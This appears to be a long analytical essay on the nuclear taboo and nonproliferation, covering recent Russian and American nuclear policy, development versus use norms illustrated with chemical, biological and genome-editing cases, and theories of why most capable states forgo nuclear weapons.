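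If the taboo is what restrains leaders, they should be little more willing to use a precise nuclear weapon, because the taboo covers even the smallest one. Goddard and Larkin find some evidence for this in Michal Smetana and Michal Onderco's Russian survey, in which respondents would not support even a demonstration explosion in an unpopulated area. But respondents would give the same answer if they feared a wider war. The Italian survey suggests that precision does matter, since most of the opponents objected to harm that a precise weapon might reduce.

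Goddard and Larkin mainly add the idea of contestation, which is argument over what norms mean and which should apply. They reject the assumption that a norm is a fixed barrier that only needs strengthening. People who want to use a weapon can appeal to norms too. Drones, for instance, helped governments justify killings that might once have counted as assassination, because officials could describe them as self-defence that spared civilians.

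A similar argument over nuclear weapons began in the 1980s. American Catholic bishops condemned deterrence because it relied on weapons of mass slaughter. The strategist Albert Wohlstetter answered that the United States therefore had moral reasons to build more accurate ones. Today the International Campaign to Abolish Nuclear Weapons (ICAN), the coalition that campaigned for the 2017 ban treaty, calls nuclear weapons the most "inhumane and indiscriminate" ever made. Supporters of precise nuclear weapons can reply that this description doesn't fit theirs. If enough people agreed, they might come to judge weapons by whether they are precise rather than whether they are nuclear, and so accept some nuclear strikes.

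Goddard and Larkin do not predict who will win this argument. Eisenhower and Dulles lost a version of it in the 1950s, when they said that small nuclear weapons were much like other munitions. Their case was weak partly because the weapons were still large and the public had just learned about fallout. Anyone who tries again will have better facts and a public that seems to care more about civilian deaths than about the line between nuclear and conventional weapons. But eighty-one years of non-use make the warning about precedent far stronger than it was in 1953.

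### Is the norm weakening?

The norm is under more strain than it was a decade ago, judging by talk, treaties and military policy, which are the signs Tannenwald looks for. Public opinion has changed less than the behaviour of governments.

The most alarming talk of using nuclear weapons has come from Russia. Since invading Ukraine in 2022, Vladimir Putin has used nuclear threats to discourage American and European support for Ukraine, and has warned that Russia would resort to nuclear weapons if its survival as a sovereign, independent state were at stake. Threats do not break the taboo as Tannenwald defines it, and they frighten people partly because nuclear use still seems exceptional. But repeated threats may make the idea of using the weapons more familiar.

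Smetana and Onderco tested whether this had happened among Russians, using a survey experiment on a representative sample. The Peace Research Center Prague's *Hope the Russians Love Their Children Too* reports that approval of nuclear strikes on NATO countries had not changed significantly since before the invasion. Russians disapproved of nuclear use about equally in imagined conflicts over Crimea and over the Baltic states.

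Smetana and Onderco think this stability may be the result of two changes that cancelled each other out. Russians have become more used to the idea of nuclear use, but also more afraid that NATO would retaliate. If so, deterrence has been making up for a weaker norm, and support for nuclear use could rise if that fear faded. People in wartime Russia may also hesitate to tell a stranger what they think, though it is hard to know which answer they would consider safer.

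There is little comparable evidence from other countries. Battistelli and Farruggia found that younger Italians were more likely than older ones to think that using nuclear weapons is sometimes appropriate. That could mean the norm is fading between generations, or only that people become more cautious as they age, and one survey isn't enough to tell which. A much larger project, *Investigating the strength of the “nuclear taboo” after Russia’s invasion of Ukraine (2026)*, reran several experiments from before the invasion, with 13,200 participants, to see whether attitudes had shifted. It also included paired experiments in the United States, Britain, France, Israel and India. The researchers presented it at a conference in June 2026, but the abstract gives no results.

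Treaties have weakened more clearly than the norm. New START, the last treaty that limited American and Russian nuclear forces, expired on 5 February 2026. *Nuclear Norms in an Era of Renewed Nuclear Competition* (Woolf, 2026) argues that informal norms now have to provide more of the restraint, while governments seem to be relying more on nuclear weapons. New START limited the size of arsenals but did not forbid their use, so its expiry is only indirect evidence about the taboo.

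American military policy is moving towards weapons and plans for limited nuclear war. In August 2026, the Arms Control Association's *U.S. to Embrace Limited Nuclear War in New Guidance* reported that the Pentagon was preparing to give tactical weapons and limited strikes a larger role. Elbridge Colby, the official in charge of defence policy, said he wanted to give the president "credible, rational nuclear options" for regional crises that did not threaten America's survival.

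According to *New Tactical Nuclear Weapons are a Strategic Blunder* (Donlevy, 2026), a bill that the Senate Armed Services Committee passed this year would let the Pentagon develop two new nuclear weapons for regional use. The Pentagon is already developing a nuclear cruise missile for ships and submarines. The main reason for the bill is China's growing arsenal, which has about 620 warheads, compared with about 4,000 each for the United States and Russia. Donlevy argues that smaller weapons make it more likely that some leader will decide to use one.

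The Pentagon responds with the credibility argument. Adm. Richard Correll, the head of US Strategic Command, said the aim was to make adversaries less likely to consider using such weapons themselves, and described it as "about deterrence first and foremost". The new plans could also slow the competition in large weapons, because they would put less emphasis on the ability to destroy an enemy's nuclear forces. The interest in smaller weapons is not entirely new. Production of the B61-12 bomb began under President Obama, and a 2018 policy review called for low-yield warheads on submarines.

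Even so, Colby goes further than promising to answer a small nuclear attack with a small one. He treats nuclear weapons as a suitable tool for conflicts in which the United States has only limited interests. In 1957 Dulles still feared that nuclear use in a local war would make the United States look ruthless. If American officials now worry less about that, the norm restrains them less than it once did. But the new guidance is still a plan, and NATO had plans for limited nuclear war for decades without ever carrying them out.

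In July Woolf suggested that the nuclear powers could begin to repair the norms by reissuing their old statements about the danger of nuclear war. Three of them did so on 19 November 2026, when Trump, Xi Jinping and Putin met in Shenzhen. Their declaration, printed in full in The National's *'Nuclear war cannot be won'* (2026), repeats Reagan and Gorbachev's famous 1985 formula and promises a dialogue about nuclear risks. According to The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (2026), the declaration set no timetable and announced no arms-control talks, and Putin said it would not force countries to comply.

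Donlevy thinks the declaration contradicts the American plans. A defender of the plans could answer that the three leaders condemned nuclear war and said nothing against a single limited strike. That answer works only if a limited strike can be kept from growing into a nuclear war, and nobody has tested whether it can.

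## Is it harder to forbid developing a technology than using it?

The nuclear taboo forbids only the use of nuclear weapons, so the Pentagon's plans for new tactical ones do not break it. A development norm would forbid building or testing such weapons and, if obeyed, would also prevent their use. Development norms are usually harder to enforce than non-use norms, mainly because a laboratory is easier to hide than an attack.

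*Toward Trustworthy AI Development* (2020) points out that states can set limits at several stages, from access to the underlying technology, through development and production of a weapon, to its use. A limit close to use makes breaches easy to see but leaves little time to stop them.

### Why development is harder to police

A nuclear attack would be obvious at once, whereas a weapons programme can run for years in facilities that look civilian. A plant that enriches uranium for power stations can also produce the uranium for a bomb's core. A 1963 American intelligence estimate described the early stages of a plutonium programme as "scarcely distinguishable from a purely peaceful program".

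This overlap varies widely between technologies. *Dual Use Deception* (Vaynman and Volpe, 2023) compares 24 military technologies by how easily outsiders can tell military from civilian versions and how widely armies and the economy use them. If the two versions look alike, other states need inspectors to catch cheating. If the technology is also widely used, those inspectors will see military and commercial secrets unrelated to the treaty. States can usually manage one of these problems but not both.

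A nuclear reactor looks much the same whatever its purpose, but an inspector inside one learns little about the country's tanks or aircraft. Vaynman and Volpe think this helps explain why states accepted intrusive inspections under the NPT. In five of their cases, military and civilian uses are hard to tell apart and inspections would also reveal a lot about a country's other military capabilities: cyber weapons, motor vehicles, recent drones, and biotechnology and space technology in their later, more widespread forms. Of these five, states agreed a treaty only on biotechnology, and that treaty had no verification system.

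Five cases are few, and motor vehicles are weak evidence because nobody seems to have tried to ban them. Technologies that changed over time provide better evidence. In 1964 the United States and the Soviet Union discussed freezing their numbers of long-range missiles. American satellites could see the Soviet launch sites, but the Soviet space programme used the same rockets and pads as the missile force. The Americans asked for inspections, the Soviets refused, and the talks failed. By the early 1970s the Soviets were putting missiles in underground silos and launching larger, different rockets into space. The Americans stopped asking for inspections, and the two countries agreed on limits.

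Three rounds of talks on anti-satellite weapons, by contrast, failed between 1978 and 1989. By the late 1970s, a spacecraft that could dock with a satellite to repair it could also wreck it, and the Soviets wanted the American Space Shuttle on the list of banned weapons. Relations between the superpowers also affected both sets of talks, but the Americans complained specifically about verification.

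The missile case also shows why a clear line matters. Schelling's line against nuclear use is unmistakable, but no equally obvious line separates a civilian nuclear programme from a weapons programme. The NPT's negotiators had to choose one, and they let states produce bomb material as long as inspectors could check what happened to it.

Norms against development also have the advantage that a government can undo a breach. It can dismantle a warhead or burn a stock of gas before anyone is hurt, whereas nothing can reverse a nuclear attack for its victims. But the people who built the weapon still know how to make it, so the government can start again faster than it did the first time.

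Finally, more people have to accept a norm against development. Nine governments can order a nuclear attack, but hundreds of laboratories and firms may have to follow a norm against a kind of research. If each actor has an independent 1 percent chance of breaking a norm in a given year, the chance that all nine governments comply is 0.99⁹, or about 91 percent. For 200 laboratories, it is 0.99²⁰⁰, or about 13 percent. A single laboratory's breach will usually do less harm than a nuclear strike, but *Toward Trustworthy AI Development* warns that agreements are harder to sustain when one actor's defection gives others a reason to defect.

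Vaynman and Volpe expect AI to have both of their problems, because military and civilian systems will look alike and both will be everywhere. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) adds that nuclear inspectors rely on physical measurements that experts can check independently, and that AI has no equivalent yet. *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (2023) still finds the nuclear precedent useful, partly because it also involved restricting companies and counting dual-use equipment across whole countries. Vaynman and Volpe call the obstacles to controlling AI insurmountable, which seems too strong given how much rockets and satellites changed in a decade. They suggest regulating behaviour instead of capabilities, and admit that states could then respond only after the damage was done. (A later section asks whether that would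 work for AI.)

### A simple model

Secrecy makes a norm easier to break by lowering the chance of detection. Let g be what an actor gains by breaking the norm, p the chance that others detect the breach, and s the actor's loss from the sanction they would then impose. An actor who cares only about these things breaks the norm when g > p × s.

Suppose g is 10 and s is 40. Open use is certain to be detected, so its expected loss is 40, which is more than g, and the actor holds back. Hidden development with a 0.2 chance of detection has an expected loss of 8, which is less than g, so the actor goes ahead. The actor holds back when the chance of detection, p, is above g/s, which is 0.25 in this example. The numbers here and in the table are illustrative, since nobody has measured them.

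| Situation | g | p | s | p × s | Does the actor hold back? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open use | 10 | 1 | 40 | 40 | Yes |
| Hidden development | 10 | 0.2 | 40 | 8 | No |
| Hidden development, better inspection | 10 | 0.3 | 40 | 12 | Yes |
| Hidden development, norm partly internalized | 7 | 0.2 | 40 | 8 | Yes |
| Hidden development, stronger stigma | 10 | 0.2 | 60 | 12 | Yes |
| Hidden development, stronger stigma and better hiding | 10 | 0.15 | 60 | 9 | No |
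| Open use by a state losing a war | 60 | 1 | 40 | 40 | No |

Internalization lowers g, because people who think an act is wrong gain less from it. Stigma raises s, because others treat the offender worse. But stigma depends on detection, so raising s from 40 to 60 adds 20 to the expected penalty for open use and only 4 to the expected penalty for hidden development. Stronger stigma may also make offenders hide more carefully, which can cancel the benefit. Internalization works without detection, so it matters most for the breaches that are hardest to detect.

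### Gas, germs and nuclear tests

The Geneva Protocol of 1925 banned the use of chemical and biological weapons in war but not their possession. Many governments reserved the right to retaliate in kind, so it was in effect a ban on first use. Vaynman and Volpe note that the protocol covered only the most observable activity. The model predicts that states would obey such a rule on the battlefield but keep building the weapons, and this is roughly what happened. The main armies largely avoided gas in the Second World War, while the United States and the Soviet Union eventually accumulated tens of thousands of tonnes of chemical weapons.

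The exceptions show that visibility alone does not prevent use. Italy used gas in Ethiopia in the 1930s, against an enemy that could not retaliate with gas. Iraq used it against Iran in the 1980s, and UN investigators confirmed this during the war. But several powerful governments did not want Iraq to lose, and the Security Council did little beyond condemning the attacks.

The Chemical Weapons Convention of 1993 added a norm against development. Its members may not make or keep chemical weapons, and international inspectors visit their military sites and chemical plants. Chemical companies pressed for limits on these inspections to protect their trade secrets. The United States finished destroying the last declared stockpile in 2023. Inspections did not prevent all cheating. Syria joined in 2013 and handed over the stocks it had declared, but international investigators found that it then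 carried out further chemical attacks. Still, the convention removed most of the world's chemical weapons. Sixty-eight years of stigma against use probably helped, because it had already made the stockpiles less valuable to the armies that owned them.

The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 was the first multilateral treaty to ban the production of a whole category of weapons, but it did not provide for inspections. The Soviet Union signed it at once, then in April 1974 set up Biopreparat, an apparently civilian network that employed at least 30,000 people at its height and bred germs that could resist antibiotics. One of its sites had at least forty fermentation tanks, each two storeys tall. Satellite photographs can show a building large enough to hold such tanks, but not whether it makes vaccines or weapons.

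In 1979 anthrax escaped from a military laboratory in Sverdlovsk and killed more than sixty people. American officials suspected a weapons programme, but Moscow blamed contaminated meat. The West learned the programme's true scale only in 1989, when Vladimir Pasechnik, one of its senior scientists, defected to Britain. Even then, the American and British governments raised the matter with Gorbachev privately, because they wanted him to succeed. So p in the model has to mean the chance of proving a violation, not just suspecting one, and s has to mean the penalty that other governments are willing to impose.

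Inspections might have exposed Biopreparat earlier, but governments have still not agreed on any. In 2001 the United States rejected a draft inspection system, arguing that it would miss cheats and endanger commercial and defence secrets, which is the dilemma Vaynman and Volpe describe.

Nuclear testing is a part of weapons development that became easy to detect. The 1963 test ban did not cover underground explosions, which were then hard to verify. The monitoring network set up for the comprehensive ban of 1996 later detected all six North Korean tests, although that treaty has never taken effect. Between 1999 and 2025, North Korea was the only country known to have tested a nuclear weapon. Detection did not deter North Korea, which evidently thought a bomb was worth the sanctions. The established nuclear powers stopped testing but kept improving their weapons by other means.

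### Human cloning and heritable genome editing

After scientists announced in 1997 that they had cloned a sheep, Dolly, governments quickly condemned cloning people, and many countries banned it. In 2005 the UN General Assembly adopted a declaration against human cloning by 84 votes to 34, with 37 abstentions. The declaration is not binding, because states could not agree on whether to also forbid cloning embryos for research. As in negotiations over weapons treaties, nearly everyone opposed the final use, but the earlier steps had other purposes.

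Nobody has produced a verified human clone, though a company linked to a religious sect claimed to have done so in 2002. The absence of human clones is weaker evidence that the norm works than it looks, because g was low from the start. Dolly was the only lamb born from 277 cloning attempts, and few people want a cloned child enough to take such risks.

Heritable genome editing, which changes an embryo's DNA so that the child will pass the change on to later generations, is a harder test. In 2018 the Chinese scientist He Jiankui announced that he had edited embryos to resist HIV and that twin girls had been born. USC's *Build-A-Baby* reports that He Jiankui and two collaborators had forged ethics documents. Other scientists condemned the experiment, and many called for a moratorium. A Chinese court sentenced He Jiankui to three years in prison, fined him three million yuan, and revealed that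 there was a third child, according to Scientific American's *Report of gene-edited human embryos sparks worries about the technology’s future uses*. No other births from edited embryos are publicly known.

The experiment stayed secret until the scientist decided to reveal it. A researcher who breaks the rules to become famous has to publish, which makes academic science easier to police than weapons research. A clinic that sells edited embryos to wealthy parents needs customers but doesn't need to publish, so this case may make future breaches look easier to detect than they will be.

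United States rules on embryo editing mostly forbid its use. For about a decade, Congress has attached a rider to each year's spending bills that stops the Food and Drug Administration from considering trials with edited embryos. According to Undark's *Embryo Editing and the Push for Artificial Inheritance* (2026), this effectively makes it illegal to start a pregnancy with an edited embryo. A separate law denies federal money to research that creates or destroys embryos, but scientists may edit them in the laboratory with non-federal money.

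Until recently, the restraint on that laboratory work was largely informal. Alexis Komor, a gene-editing researcher at the University of California, San Diego, described it to Scientific American as a kind of "gentleman's agreement" among American academics. In June 2026 a Columbia University team led by Dieter Egli reported that it had edited human embryos with what Zimmer (2026), in the New York Times, called unprecedented accuracy. Although the team did not intend the embryos for pregnancies, Komor thinks the work may have broken the agreement and opened the way to enhancement. Egli disagrees and points to the toxic effects his team found. Embryos stopped developing when the researchers delivered the editing tool as RNA, but survived when they delivered it as a protein. Most of the edited embryos also had different DNA in different cells. The informal norm was never worldwide, because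 researchers in China had used the same technique on embryos since 2017.

Companies are now challenging the norm openly. In August 2025 the entrepreneur Cathy Tie told NPR (2025) that her new company wanted to work on gene-edited babies "in the light, with transparency and with good intentions". That company closed in March 2026 after a dispute between its founders, and Tie started another, Origin Genomics, which promises to work only in the United States and within the law. In September, *Making gene-edited babies is illegal* (Stein, 2026) reported that Origin Genomics was arguing that the ban should be reconsidered. Another startup, Preventive, has reportedly considered working in the United Arab Emirates. Max Berry, a co-founder of a third company, told a conference in 2025 that with enough money someone could probably implant edited embryos abroad within 12 to 24 months.

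Scientific societies have responded by restating the norm. In May 2025, three of them called for a ten-year international moratorium on heritable human genome editing. They reaffirmed it that November in ISCT's *Global Scientific Consortium Re-affirms Position on Human Heritable Genome Editing* (2025), which cites commercial efforts to make such editing seem normal. In August 2026, Smith and Hunt (2026) repeated the case for a moratorium of at least ten years in *Society is not ready to bet on embryo editing*, citing a lack of medical need, unproven safety and unresolved ethical questions. Knoepfler (2026), in *New human embryo editing advances require tough conversations on ethical boundaries*, also wants a temporary moratorium on heritable use, but calls the laboratory work exciting.

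The norm still exists by Finnemore and Sikkink's test, because companies feel obliged to justify themselves. But it looks weaker than it did in 2019. Some challengers now dispute whether the ban should exist, and that kind of argument tends to weaken a norm. Its defenders also rely heavily on the argument that the technique is unsafe, which loses force as the technique improves. Robin Lovell-Badge, a biologist who helped organise the three international summits on the subject, told Undark that the technology is not yet safe enough but is "definitely getting there".

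The gain from breaking the norm may also grow. For most couples at risk of passing on a genetic disease, clinics can already test embryos and choose a healthy one. A 2019 analysis of 19 disorders estimated that editing could help with fewer than a dozen American births a year. Berry concludes that the real purpose of editing is enhancement, such as smarter or taller children. Many experts doubt that editing could do much for intelligence, which depends on many genes and on upbringing. But parents might still pay for it, and others might then feel they had to do the same.

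A breach would also be hard to reverse, since edited people could pass the changes to their children, and it could make another breach easier. Krishanu Saha, a biomedical engineer, told Scientific American that some people treat the 2018 births as evidence of safety because nobody has reported problems with the twins.

Restricting access to the tools is one promising form of restraint. The Broad Institute, which licenses several of the main gene-editing techniques, told Undark that its written licences prohibit any use for heritable changes. A licence can bind a company before it edits any embryos, but it will not stop someone willing to infringe a patent abroad.

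### The case for acting before the technology exists

Some people argue that norms against developing a technology can be stronger than norms against using it because they act earlier. Boy Vijlbrief, a medical ethicist, explained the problem to Undark using the Collingridge dilemma, in which a new technology is easy to govern but nobody knows enough to govern it well, and by the time people understand it, it may be too widespread to change. At first there are no factories to close, no officers whose careers depend on the weapon and no investors waiting for a return. In the model, this means g is small. If g is 5 instead of 10, even a detection chance of 0.2 is enough to deter.

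The Outer Space Treaty of 1967, for example, banned nuclear weapons in orbit before either superpower had come to rely on them. It had no inspection system because American officials believed their own intelligence would reveal any violation. A few years later, satellites had become so useful and so hard to tell apart that talks on anti-satellite weapons failed.

A norm against use, such as the nuclear taboo, also has to hold when a leader is losing a war and the gain from using the weapon looks largest, as in the last row of the table. A government that never built the weapon cannot give in to that temptation. Building one takes years, during which the gain is more distant and other states have repeated chances to notice. If other states had an independent 0.2 chance of detection each year, they would discover a five-year programme with probability 1 − 0.8⁵ ≈ 0.67, far above the 0.25 needed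 to deter.

This is the best argument for development norms, and the simple comparison between open use and hidden development leaves it out. But the yearly chances of detection may be neither high nor independent, because a programme that has fooled outsiders once can often fool them again in the same way. If the chance had been an independent 0.2 each year, Biopreparat would have had less than a 4 percent chance of reaching 1989 without anyone proving what it was, as it did.

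Early bans may also look more effective than they are, because governments most readily give up what they do not much want. The United States had already renounced biological weapons in 1969, partly because its officials thought nuclear weapons made them unnecessary. The Soviet Union wanted them more and cheated on the ban. The NPT is a better test because many governments have had strong reasons to want nuclear weapons, yet most of the states that could build them have not.

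## Why do most states that could build nuclear weapons not build them?

President Kennedy warned in March 1963 that there might soon be 15 to 25 nuclear powers. Carl Robichaud writes in the magazine Asterisk that Kennedy was relying on a secret study by his defence secretary, Robert McNamara. McNamara named eight countries that might have the bomb by 1973: China, Sweden, India, Australia, Japan, South Africa, West Germany and Israel. He expected many more to follow as the cost fell.

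The list of eight was a reasonable guess. China and Israel had the bomb by 1973, India tested a device in 1974, and South Africa built six weapons in the 1980s before dismantling them. But it was a mistake to expect many more nuclear states. Four states had nuclear weapons when Kennedy spoke, and nine have them now. Of the five newcomers, only Pakistan and North Korea were not on McNamara's list.

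Most forecasters of the time assumed that any country able to build the bomb would do so. But by the mid-1990s about thirty countries had the industry and expertise to build one quickly, according to an estimate cited in Sagan's *Why Do States Build Nuclear Weapons?* (1996). SWP, a German foreign-policy institute, counts more than 20 states that have considered acquiring nuclear weapons since the NPT took effect in 1970, in *The NPT Is Dead, Long Live the NPT!* (2026). Of these, only India, Pakistan and North Korea have them today.

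### Security, domestic politics and norms

Scott Sagan set out three models of why states build nuclear weapons or refrain. In the security model, a state builds them to meet a serious military threat, especially a nuclear one, and refrains if it faces no such threat or an ally protects it. In this model, nuclear weapons spread through a chain reaction: the Soviet Union built them in response to the United States, China in response to both superpowers, India in response to China, and Pakistan in response to India.

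In the domestic politics model, the bomb serves the interests of particular people inside the state, such as nuclear scientists who want money and prestige or politicians who need votes. Sagan's main example is India, which first tested a device in 1974, ten years after China did. If India had urgently needed a deterrent, it could have had one by the late 1960s. Indira Gandhi approved the test on the advice of a few scientists and aides, and her defence minister learned of the final decision only ten days before the test. Her government was very unpopular, and its public support rose by a third in the month after the test.

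In the norms model, the bomb is a symbol of what kind of state a country is, much as some poor countries run a national airline because they think a modern state should have one. Charles de Gaulle wanted French nuclear weapons largely so that France would remain a great power. The security model does not easily explain France's decision, because West Germany, Italy, Sweden and several other European countries faced much the same Soviet threat and had similar reasons to doubt American protection, yet did not build the bomb.

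Sagan complains that scholars often start from a nuclear decision and work backwards to the threat that "must" have caused it. South Africa shows how this can mislead. President F. W. de Klerk said that South Africa built its weapons because of Soviet expansion and the Cuban troops who arrived in Angola in 1975, and gave them up because those dangers ended. But South African research on nuclear explosives began in 1971, and the prime minister approved a small number of devices in 1974. De Klerk started the process of dismantling the weapons in September 1989, before the Berlin Wall fell. His government also burned the programme's records before admitting that the programme had existed, which suggests that the government did not want the African National Congress to inherit the bomb.

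That evidence explains how the programme started better than how it ended. A ceasefire in Angola and a deal on Namibian independence had already made South Africa safer by the end of 1988, so de Klerk's explanation for disarming could still be partly true. *Examining Contending Explanatory Models of Nuclear Proliferation* compares several countries and concludes that politics and norms matter but are influenced by security, so they cannot replace the security model.

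### Protection and pressure

Debs and Monteiro give the most careful version of the security model in *Nuclear Politics*. They argue that a state needs both the willingness and the opportunity to build the bomb. It is willing only if it faces a grave threat and has no reliable ally. It has the opportunity only if its own forces or an ally can deter enemies from attacking it before the bomb is ready. Their article *The Strategic Logic of Nuclear Proliferation* points out that a weak state therefore tends to lack the opportunity if it has no powerful ally, and the willingness if it has a reliable one. This leaves only a few candidates, namely strong states and weak states with allies that are not fully committed to protecting them.

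West Germany is a problem for this theory. The United States guaranteed its defense by treaty, stationed hundreds of thousands of troops there, and kept nuclear weapons on its soil to which German soldiers had physical access. The political scientist Nicholas Miller points out in *Article Review 50* (2016) that Debs and Monteiro cannot explain why West Germany was still interested in a bomb of its own. West Germany was not unusual, since 12 of the 27 states under American protection explored or pursued nuclear weapons during the Cold War.

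Gerzhoy gives a better answer in *Alliance Coercion and Nuclear Restraint*. An ally's promise of protection never fully reassures a threatened state, because the ally may change its mind in twenty years. The state therefore wants both the promise and the bomb. To stop it from building the bomb, the protector has to threaten to leave if it does and promise to stay if it doesn't. The threat works only on a state that depends heavily on its protector, as West Germany did.

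Domestic politics also influenced West Germany's decision to sign the NPT, even under American pressure. Keith Payne's *German Nuclear Independence from Washington?* (2026) recounts how bitterly West Germans argued over the treaty. Franz Josef Strauss, the finance minister, feared that it would leave Germany "boxed in". American pressure had narrowed West Germany's choices, but the government signed only after the election of September 1969 made Willy Brandt, who supported the treaty, chancellor.

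Gavin (2015) argues in *Strategies of Inhibition* that the United States tried to stop both friends and enemies from getting nuclear weapons because it wanted to stay safe from nuclear attack and free to act. He says it treated both groups in much the same way, using treaties, security guarantees, sanctions and sometimes preventive attack.

Miller (2014), in *The Secret Success of Nonproliferation Sanctions*, argues that the threat of sanctions has deterred states from starting weapons programmes. Congress made that threat credible in the late 1970s, and governments that depended on the United States did not start programmes because they could foresee the consequences. Those that went ahead were isolated regimes with little to lose, so sanctions failed when they came. Sanctions were therefore imposed only on countries that the threat had already failed to deter, such as Pakistan and North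 Korea, which makes them look like the least successful of these tools. Miller supports this argument with statistics covering 1950 to 2000 and the histories of South Korea and Taiwan.

In H-Diplo/ISSF's *Roundtable XI-9* (2019), a discussion of Miller's later book, critics reply that other things changed at about the same time. After India's test in 1974, the main exporters of nuclear technology formed what became the Nuclear Suppliers Group and restricted sales of sensitive equipment. A government might have given up its weapons effort because of the threat of sanctions or because nobody would sell it a reprocessing plant, which extracts plutonium from used reactor fuel. The Soviet Union was also restraining its own allies, which can be missed in an account centred on Washington.

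### Trade, leaders and reputation

According to the political scientist Etel Solingen, how much a government stands to lose by building nuclear weapons depends on its ruling coalition. A coalition of exporters, banks and finance ministries needs foreign markets and investment, and a secret bomb would put both at risk. A regime that depends on protected industries and the army has less to lose. Argentina and Brazil fit this explanation well, since both ran suspicious nuclear programmes under military rule and abandoned them after more liberal civilian governments took over. Under the security model, Argentina should have tried harder to build a bomb after it lost the Falklands war to a nuclear-armed state in 1982.

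Solingen's and Miller's theories support each other because the regimes that can ignore sanctions are mostly the ones that trade little. This overlap also makes the theories hard to tell apart in the data.

In *The Psychology of Nuclear Proliferation* (2006), Jacques Hymans argues that the decision to build a bomb is so drastic that only "oppositional nationalists" take it. These are leaders who fear a foreign rival but also feel proudly equal or superior to it. Such leaders are rare, which would explain why nuclear-armed states are too. The theory also accounts for sudden changes of policy. Australia's prime minister John Gorton was very reluctant about the NPT around 1970, but Gough Whitlam's government ratified it in early 1973, within weeks of taking office, although Australia's region was no safer. But a leader's attitudes are hard to measure from speeches, and a country's dependence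 on others may stop even an oppositional nationalist from building the bomb.

Maria Rost Rublee makes the fullest case that norms explain this restraint in *Nonproliferation Norms* (2009). She distinguishes leaders who come to believe that a bomb would be wrong or useless from those who comply with the norm to win approval or avoid disgrace, and from those who want to resemble countries they admire. Sagan had earlier argued that a nuclear test brought a country prestige in the 1960s, but that by the 1990s prestige came from belonging to the NPT, and the states that had most recently sought nuclear weapons were Iraq and North Korea.

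### Does the NPT itself restrain anyone?

By 2026 the NPT had 191 members, and very few of them had built nuclear weapons after promising not to. The treaty may not explain this restraint, because states with no interest in the bomb joined first, and Argentina, Brazil, India, Israel, Pakistan and South Africa stayed out while they had nuclear programmes.

Comparing treaty members with non-members can be badly misleading. Suppose that 20 of 100 states want the bomb, and that half of those 20 will start a programme whether or not they join the treaty. The 80 uninterested states all join, along with 10 of the interested ones. Five of the 90 members then start programmes, or about 6 percent, compared with five of the 10 non-members, or 50 percent. The treaty looks very effective although it has restrained nobody. A fair comparison would cover only the 20 interested states, where the rate is 50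 percent both inside and outside the treaty, but those states are hard to identify because governments that want a bomb do not advertise it.

Statistical studies have reached different conclusions about whether the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) reduces proliferation. CSIS's *Statistically Identifying the NPT's Effect on Nuclear Proliferation* reports that six of 13 studies found less proliferation among treaty members, while the other seven found mixed results or no significant relationship. The exact start and end dates of many secret programmes are unknown, and because few states have built the bomb, reclassifying a couple of them can change a study's result.

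Matthew Fuhrmann and Yonatan Lupu came closest to a fair comparison of NPT members and non-members in a 2016 study. They used each country's other characteristics to estimate how likely it was to ratify the treaty in a given year, then matched similar cases in which one country had joined and the other had not. In the matched sample, the estimated chance of pursuing nuclear weapons in a given year was 6.65 percent for a non-member and 1.14 percent for a member.

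The method can match countries only on what researchers can observe, so a hidden desire for nuclear weapons could still distort the result. Fuhrmann and Lupu calculated that such a hidden factor would have to be quite large to reverse the direction of their finding. The treaty therefore probably restrains some states, though the true effect could be much smaller than sixfold.

The Non-Proliferation Treaty could plausibly restrain states in several ways. Inspections, though far from perfect, raise the risk of getting caught. A new government that wants the bomb may inherit the treaty from its predecessor, and expelling the inspectors would reveal its plans. Even if the treaty only separated states that wanted the bomb from those that didn't, it could still be useful. Kaplow (2015) argues that when states join or refuse several such agreements, others learn what they want and can act on that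 information. A government that is confident its neighbours won't build a bomb has less reason to build one itself.

### Sweden, Japan, South Korea and Ukraine

Sweden was technically advanced and close to the Soviet Union, and as a neutral state it had no formal ally. The simple security model predicts that such a country will build a bomb. Sweden began secret research soon after Hiroshima, and in the 1950s its military commanders wanted small nuclear weapons to use against an invasion. But the governing Social Democrats were divided, and the party's women's organisation was strongly opposed. The government kept postponing a decision, and in 1968 Sweden signed the NPT.

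Debs and Monteiro treat Sweden as a case of a loose alliance. Swedish officers secretly prepared to cooperate with NATO, and may reasonably have expected American help in a war. *The End of Inhibition?* (Anderson, Bell and Tretter, 2023) includes Sweden among the countries that Washington coerced or persuaded into giving up their nuclear efforts. Both points help explain Sweden's decision, but neither explains why it hesitated for so long when France, which had a formal American guarantee, did not. Domestic opposition explains that better. The norm written into the NPT came too late to cause the hesitation, though the wider revulsion against nuclear weapons in the 1950s probably contributed to it.

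Every explanation for nuclear restraint predicts it in Japan, so the case is less informative than its fame suggests. Japan had an American guarantee, an economy that depended on trade, and a public that had experienced atomic bombing. Yet it began moving towards a bomb after China's 1964 test, according to a passage by Miller quoted in The Dish's *Our War Against Nuclear War* (2014). Prime Minister Eisaku Sato privately told the American ambassador that it was only common sense to have nuclear weapons if others had them. President Johnson promised him American protection in January 1965. In 1967 Sato announced that Japan would not possess or make nuclear weapons or allow them into the country, but Japan did not ratify the NPT until 1976.

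That sequence supports the view that public revulsion alone did not settle the matter for Japanese leaders, and that protection was important. It does not show that protection would have been enough without the revulsion.

South Korea provides the strongest evidence that pressure restrains states. President Park Chung-hee started a secret weapons programme in the early 1970s, when the United States was withdrawing some of its troops. South Korea ratified the NPT in April 1975 while it was still trying to buy a reprocessing plant from France. American officials warned Park that the purchase would endanger South Korea's relationship with the United States, and he cancelled it in early 1976. The norm did not restrain Park, who was prepared to ratify the treaty and break it. Gerzhoy's theory fits the case closely, because troop withdrawals prompted the programme and a threat to the alliance stopped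 the purchase. Miller would add that Park took the risk because the United States had not yet shown that it would punish such programmes.

Ukraine became independent in 1991 with more than 4,000 Soviet nuclear weapons on its territory. Several prominent realists thought it should keep some of them to deter Russia. Domestic politics also favored keeping them. Support for doing so rose from 18 percent in May 1992 to as much as 45 percent in the summer of 1993, and Leonid Kuchma, who became president in 1994, came from the missile industry. Yet in November 1994 parliament voted overwhelmingly to join the NPT without nuclear weapons, and the last warheads left Ukraine by June 1996.

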